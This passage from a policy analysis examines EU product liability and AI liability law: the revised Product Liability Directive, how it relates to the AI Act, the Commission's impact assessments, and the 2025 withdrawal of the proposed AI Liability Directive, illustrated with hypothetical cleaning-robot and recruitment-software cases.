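Bauer and Sisto (2023), of the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argued in *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU* that the Commission had underestimated the harm to technology companies. Their best point is that the Commission proposed a broader law than it had recommended in its impact assessment. Option 1b covered safety-relevant software, whereas the proposal of September 2022 covered all software. The proposal limited compensation to certain kinds of harm, which makes the difference smaller. For example, payroll software that miscalculates a salary would not give rise to a claim.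 But the proposal did cover the loss or corruption of data, which almost any program can cause.

Bauer and Sisto also complained that the Commission had left out digital services connected to products and had not properly examined psychological harm. The options include both, but the Commission made no separate estimate for either. They were also right that the Commission's estimates for software covered only the computing and information sector, although consultancies and healthcare companies supply software too. Carmakers are a weaker example, because the 1985 Directive already made them liable for their vehicles.

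Their own figures are less convincing. They warned that software developers' liability premiums would rise by 25 percent on average, and attributed the figure to the Commission's estimates. It includes the cost of covering discrimination and privacy claims, which the Commission had rejected along with option 1c. They also applied the increase to a company's whole premium, whereas the Commission had applied its percentages only to the 1 to 2 percent of the premium linked to the Directive. Even a 25 percent rise in that portion would add at most half a percent to the total.

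Bauer and Sisto then used regressions to estimate the economic damage from legal uncertainty. Across all the industries they studied, a 10 percent fall in regulatory quality was associated with a 4.6 percent fall in value added. But they measured regulatory quality with a World Bank index of how well governments make and carry out policy in general. They did not show that a new product liability law would lower a country's score by 10 percent, or at all, and they acknowledged that their results show correlation, not necessarily causation.

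They also misquote the Board as concluding that "there is an underestimation" of uninsured firms' costs. Those words do not appear in the Board's opinion. The Board asked the department to acknowledge the risk of a "likely underestimation", which is close in meaning.

### The revised Directive

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the revised Directive in October 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It keeps liability without fault, the normal burden of proof, the three-year limit for starting proceedings and the general ten-year limit on liability. It also keeps the development risk defence, though Member States may restrict it under certain conditions.

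Most of the changes follow options 1b and 2a. Refurbishers, authorised representatives and fulfilment service providers can be liable, and the law removes the EUR 500 threshold. It covers all software, as the Commission had proposed, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim compensation for medically recognised psychological harm and for the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. Producers cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after sale if an update under their control caused it. This would help the family in the stroller accident, where an update may have caused the robot to fail to detect the stroller.

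Under the final law, courts can order producers to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link in cases like those in option 2a. If a product's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. A true reversal of the burden of proof would not require this, although Bauer and Sisto had called the Commission's version a "de facto reversal". The law also lets defendants ask claimants for evidence, a safeguard Bauer and Sisto had recommended.

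The law departs most from the assessment on latent injuries. It makes producers liable for up to 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, compared with 15 years in option 2a. The Commission had discarded even a 20-year period, although that would have applied to all claims. Its cost estimates therefore do not cover the 25-year period.

Member States must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explained in October that, under the Directive, companies that sell AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) under their own brand will be liable without fault if an agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

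The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A robot in use before then will normally stay under the 1985 rules, even if it injures someone years later. Victims may have to wait if their government misses the deadline for putting the Directive into national law, because they cannot sue a private company on the basis of an EU directive alone. Until then, courts would have to apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as possible.

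## The link to the AI Act and the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

Both departments assumed that the AI Act would become law, and the justice department based much of its proposal on the Act's definitions, records and duties. The Board thought the departments had not fully worked out how the three laws would fit together. If the Act made AI safer, there would be less harm to compensate, and the baseline for the AI Liability Directive had to reflect that. The two liability proposals also covered many of the same products, and the Commission had to explain why this was not a problem.

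### What the assessments took from the AI Act

The European Commission's justice department adopted the draft AI Act's definitions of an AI system, its "provider" and its "user", meaning a business or public body that operates the system. The draft Act defined AI as software that uses techniques such as machine learning, logic or statistics to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition included simple programs that follow fixed rules, although the Commission did not think such programs caused victims any special difficulty. The Commission accepted the broad definition so that victims would not have to prove that a system was opaque or autonomous before they could get help.

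The Act was also meant to supply evidence. Providers of high-risk systems have to write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and give users instructions. But the draft Act gave injured people no right to see any of this. They could only ask national authorities for documents under existing access rules. The documentation is also designed for regulators checking whether a system is safe, so it may not explain why a particular input led to a harmful output. The justice department therefore added its own disclosure rule and presumptions.

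The Act's duties would also help courts decide whether somebody was at fault. Courts usually compare the defendant's behaviour with what a reasonable person would have done, which is easier when a specific rule applies, such as a traffic rule. Under the draft Act, the cleaning company would have to follow the robot's instructions, monitor its operation and make sure any input data under its control suited the robot's purpose. The provider would have to correct a system that did not meet the requirements. For AI that is not high-risk, the European Commission could only suggest that courts look at any voluntary codes of conduct an industry had written. It gave autonomous drones as an example of a technology that can cause harm but falls outside the Act's requirements.

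In product liability cases, the same requirements would help show what level of safety the public is entitled to expect. A breach could also lead a court to presume that the product was defective, and the victim would not have to show that anyone had been careless. The European Commission pointed out that the Act would regulate the provider of an AI system, but that the provider might not count as a "producer" under the 1985 Directive and so might not be liable if the system was defective and injured someone.

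The AI Act depended on liability law in turn. In its 2021 assessment of the Act, the Commission wrote that only the Act and future liability rules together could fully solve the problems it identified. It expected the threat of compensation claims to give companies a reason to obey the Act beyond fines and product withdrawals.

### How much harm would the Act prevent?

The Board asked the justice department to include the AI Act's likely benefits in the baseline. It also doubted whether the supporting studies and consultations had taken those benefits into account.

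The European Commission replied that it had assumed safety would improve, "albeit only in qualitative terms", because nobody had estimated the size of the improvement. It argued that some accidents would still happen because the Act sets an acceptable level of risk rather than requiring absolute safety. It also expected the growth of AI to make liability claims more frequent overall. These points show there would still be some harm to compensate, but the Board had wanted to know how much the problem would shrink.

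A reduction could have appeared in the Commission's market projections. It estimated that the part of the EU's AI market affected by unclear or differing liability rules would grow as follows:

| | 2021 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | EUR 1.739 billion | EUR 10.204 billion | 5.9 times |
| High estimate | EUR 4.973 billion | EUR 21.342 billion | 4.3 times |

The Commission described this as an "almost seven- to ten-fold" increase, but its own figures show smaller increases. Those in the table match the annual growth rates of 44 to 56 percent given in an annex.

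The European Commission assumed in its projections that the affected part of the market would grow in proportion to the whole. It acknowledged that this depended partly on how far new safety rules reduced harm, but it made no deduction for them. It called the assumption conservative because AI systems were becoming more complex and autonomous. It then used the 2025 figures to calculate the expected benefit of EUR 500 million to EUR 1.1 billion, which therefore does not account for the AI Act either. The estimated insurance costs also leave out the Act's effect, although the Commission expected it to reduce premiums in the long run.

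The Commission also said that the supporting studies had taken the AI Act into account. This is doubtful for at least one important input to the market estimate, the share of companies that saw liability as a barrier to using AI. That share came from a 2020 survey, in which 43 percent of companies planning to adopt AI named liability as an obstacle. The Commission did not propose the Act until April 2021, so those companies could not have known what it would require.

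The missing deduction makes little difference to the 2025 figures, because the final Act's main high-risk duties were not due to apply until August 2026. It matters more for the later years of the ten-year period the Commission used to compare its options.

### Two proposals for one robot

The Board raised the overlap between the proposals in its opinion on product liability. The European Commission conceded that both covered AI software and products containing AI, but said they applied "in different legal situations". The Product Liability Directive dealt with claims against producers for defects, while the AI Liability Directive dealt with existing national claims based on fault. The Commission expected victims to bring fault-based claims mainly against people other than the producer, or for damage that the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

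The table applies this division to the cleaning robot and to a job applicant whom recruitment software rejects because of her ethnic origin:

| Claim | Revised Product Liability Directive | Proposed AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The baby's injury, against the cleaning company | No | Yes, if the company was at fault |
| The baby's injury, against the robot's manufacturer | Yes | Yes, if the manufacturer was at fault |
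| A shop's broken window, against the robot's manufacturer | No, because the victim is a business | Yes, if the manufacturer was at fault |
| Discrimination, against the employer or the software developer | No | Yes, if national law provides a fault-based claim |

The division works for three of the four claims, but not for the baby's claim against the manufacturer, where the defendant and the damage are the same under both laws and only the legal ground differs. The family could plead both a defect and negligence, and the court would then have to apply two similar sets of rules on disclosure and presumptions. The European Commission correctly noted that national systems already allow one person to be liable on several grounds, and the family could not recover the same loss twice. But the negligence claim would add little, because the product claim does not require proof of fault.

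The two departments also disagreed about which AI systems the new rules on proof would cover. In the product liability assessment, the European Commission wrote that the rules concerned "only high-risk or highly autonomous/opaque AI systems". In the AI liability assessment, one of the three measures applied to every AI system, and the Commission expressly rejected a test based on autonomy or opacity. The internal market department may have been describing where the rules would matter most in practice. But the difference could decide a case, because only the first description would require someone harmed by a low-risk system to prove first that it was opaque. The proposal of September 2022 fell between the two, covering all AI systems but restricting the presumption for those that were not high-risk.

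### The rejected job applicant

Recruitment software is a good test of the division because the Commission used it to illustrate harm that only the AI Liability Directive would address. The internal market department had rejected option 1c, which would have made developers liable for discrimination even when they were not at fault.

Under EU equality law, once a job applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. Those facts are hard to get when the recruitment software's criteria are secret. The draft AI Act classified recruitment systems as high-risk, so the applicant could have asked a court to order disclosure of the records. With an expert's help, she might have found that the software gave weight to a factor closely correlated with ethnic origin, such as postcode. An unjustified refusal to disclose the records would also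 have counted in her favour.

The European Commission also explained how the presumption of causation would help. If the applicant showed that the developer had neglected its duty to use good training data, the court would presume that this had caused the discrimination.

But many employers use software to rank applicants and leave the final decision to a recruiter. The Commission's view was that AI which only advises a human causes no special problem of proof, and it gave the example of a doctor. This view is less convincing for hiring, because a recruiter may follow a ranking without knowing it is biased, and the applicant would still need to find out how the software produced it. The disclosure rule could have helped the applicant, but the Commission considered the measure on explaining the system's output irrelevant in such cases.

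Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, a discrimination victim's compensation would still have depended on where she lived, because the proposal left the types of compensable damage to national law. The European Commission found that the vast majority of Member States compensate victims of discrimination, but that the amounts vary widely and experts consider them insufficient.

The boundary between the two laws is also less clear in the final version of the Product Liability Directive, because it covers all software and medically recognised psychological harm. If the applicant were diagnosed with depression caused by the rejection, she might try to sue the developer for that injury without proving fault. She would still have to persuade a court that biased software is "defective", a concept based on safety. She could not claim for the discrimination itself or for lost wages.

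### Parliament's second assessment

Work on the AI Liability Directive stopped while Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, negotiated the AI Act. In July 2024 the European Commission sent them an updated text that matched the wording of the final Act. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the update also gave companies that deploy AI more responsibility.

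Parliament's legal affairs committee, which led the work on the proposal, had meanwhile asked the EPRS for a complementary impact assessment. The EPRS published it on 19 September 2024. Like the Board, the EPRS criticised the Commission for examining too few options, as Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability* explains. The EPRS also thought the Commission's analysis of costs and benefits was too short, especially for strict liability.

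The EPRS recommended a much broader law covering general-purpose AI (such as the models behind chatbots), other "high-impact" systems and ordinary software. It also discussed combining fault-based and strict liability. It suggested replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability, which would apply directly in every Member State and so leave less room for national differences.

A general law on software would have partly answered the Board's question about why the Commission wanted a special law for AI, and it would have avoided disputes over whether a particular program counts as AI. But it would have overlapped even more with the revised Product Liability Directive, and its larger scope would have made agreement harder to reach.

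### How the Commission withdrew the proposal

Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of Parliament, was responsible for the proposal in the legal affairs committee and had drafted Parliament's 2020 resolution. According to Bird & Bird, in July 2024 he was concerned about overlap with the new product liability rules but believed there were enough "loopholes" to justify going ahead. On 21 January 2025 he published a timetable for adopting the directive by February 2026. Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) adds that a six-week consultation began on 3 February.

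Eight days later, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme. It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason and said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. The one-sentence explanation, quoted in Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg*, does not mention the Board or the impact assessment.

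The deadlock was still only a prediction by the Commission, because neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a position. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing. But the prediction was plausible, since most governments had avoided taking sides in 2022 and Parliament was divided. Euronews' *European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules* reported that the centre-left, left and green groups wanted to continue, while the centre-right and conservative groups broadly supported withdrawal. Voss, who wanted to continue, therefore disagreed with most of his own centre-right group.

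Political pressure may also have contributed to the withdrawal. The announcement followed a Paris summit where US Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's approach to regulating AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* also mentions the technology industry's campaign for simpler regulation.

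Parliament's internal market committee was moving towards rejection before the announcement. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, wrote in the committee's draft opinion in January 2025 that adopting the directive was "premature and unnecessary" at this stage. BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks* reports that he also argued the proposal lacked supporting evidence and could harm innovation and competitiveness. On 20 May the committee adopted the opinion by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The committee asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting the directive.

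The European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in a notice dated 6 October 2025 and did not propose a replacement at the same time. Some members of Parliament wanted to challenge the withdrawal in court, but the legal affairs committee rejected the idea on 3 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

### Was the withdrawal a mistake?

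Supporters of the withdrawal argue that existing law is enough. The law firm Reed Smith pointed to ordinary national liability rules and the revised Product Liability Directive, which now covers software. In Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive*, analyst Enza Iannopollo of the research company Forrester similarly expected the withdrawal to change little.

This argument is good for claims by people injured by defective products. The family in the stroller accident can sue the robot's manufacturer and the supplier of its vision software without proving fault, and courts can order both to disclose evidence. The argument is much weaker for claims against the cleaning company, for businesses that suffer damage, and for victims of discrimination. The Commission had justified making two proposals on the grounds that the Product Liability Directive does not cover such claims.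 The job applicant now has to rely mainly on national discrimination law and on the EU's data protection rules, which provide compensation only if somebody processed her data unlawfully.

The argument that the directive was premature is stronger. The Commission had found no court cases in which victims' claims had failed because of AI's special characteristics, and its estimates of costs and benefits depended heavily on assumptions. Waiting would allow legislators to see how courts apply the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. But the withdrawal ended the planned targeted review, so the Commission has no duty under this proposal to collect the evidence that was missing in 2022.

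Critics quoted in ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", while industry representatives hoped it would help tidy up a patchwork of AI rules. However, it could make liability law more fragmented. In 2022 the European Commission predicted that, without EU action, some Member States would change their own rules and others would leave the problem to the courts. Companies operating across borders would then face higher costs, and in countries that did nothing, some victims would find it almost impossible to prove their claims. The proposal set only minimum standards, so many national differences would have remained, but it would have given claimants across the EU the same basic help with evidence.

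Some critics of the proposal wanted stricter rules. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study completed in July for the legal affairs committee, argued for strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible towards the victim. Victims would not have to prove fault. The cleaning company, for example, could pay the family and then recover the money from whoever had caused the accident. But the plan would revive the option that businesses had opposed most strongly, and the study does not represent Parliament's official position.

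For now, records kept under the AI Act may still help victims, but their access depends on the type of claim. In a product liability case, the family can use the revised Directive's disclosure rules against the manufacturer. In a negligence case against the cleaning company, they need a national rule that lets them obtain its logs.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. The start date would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to as late as August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Until the duties apply, the Act does not require companies to keep the records that a claimant would need, so a court cannot treat a failure to keep them as a breach of the Act.
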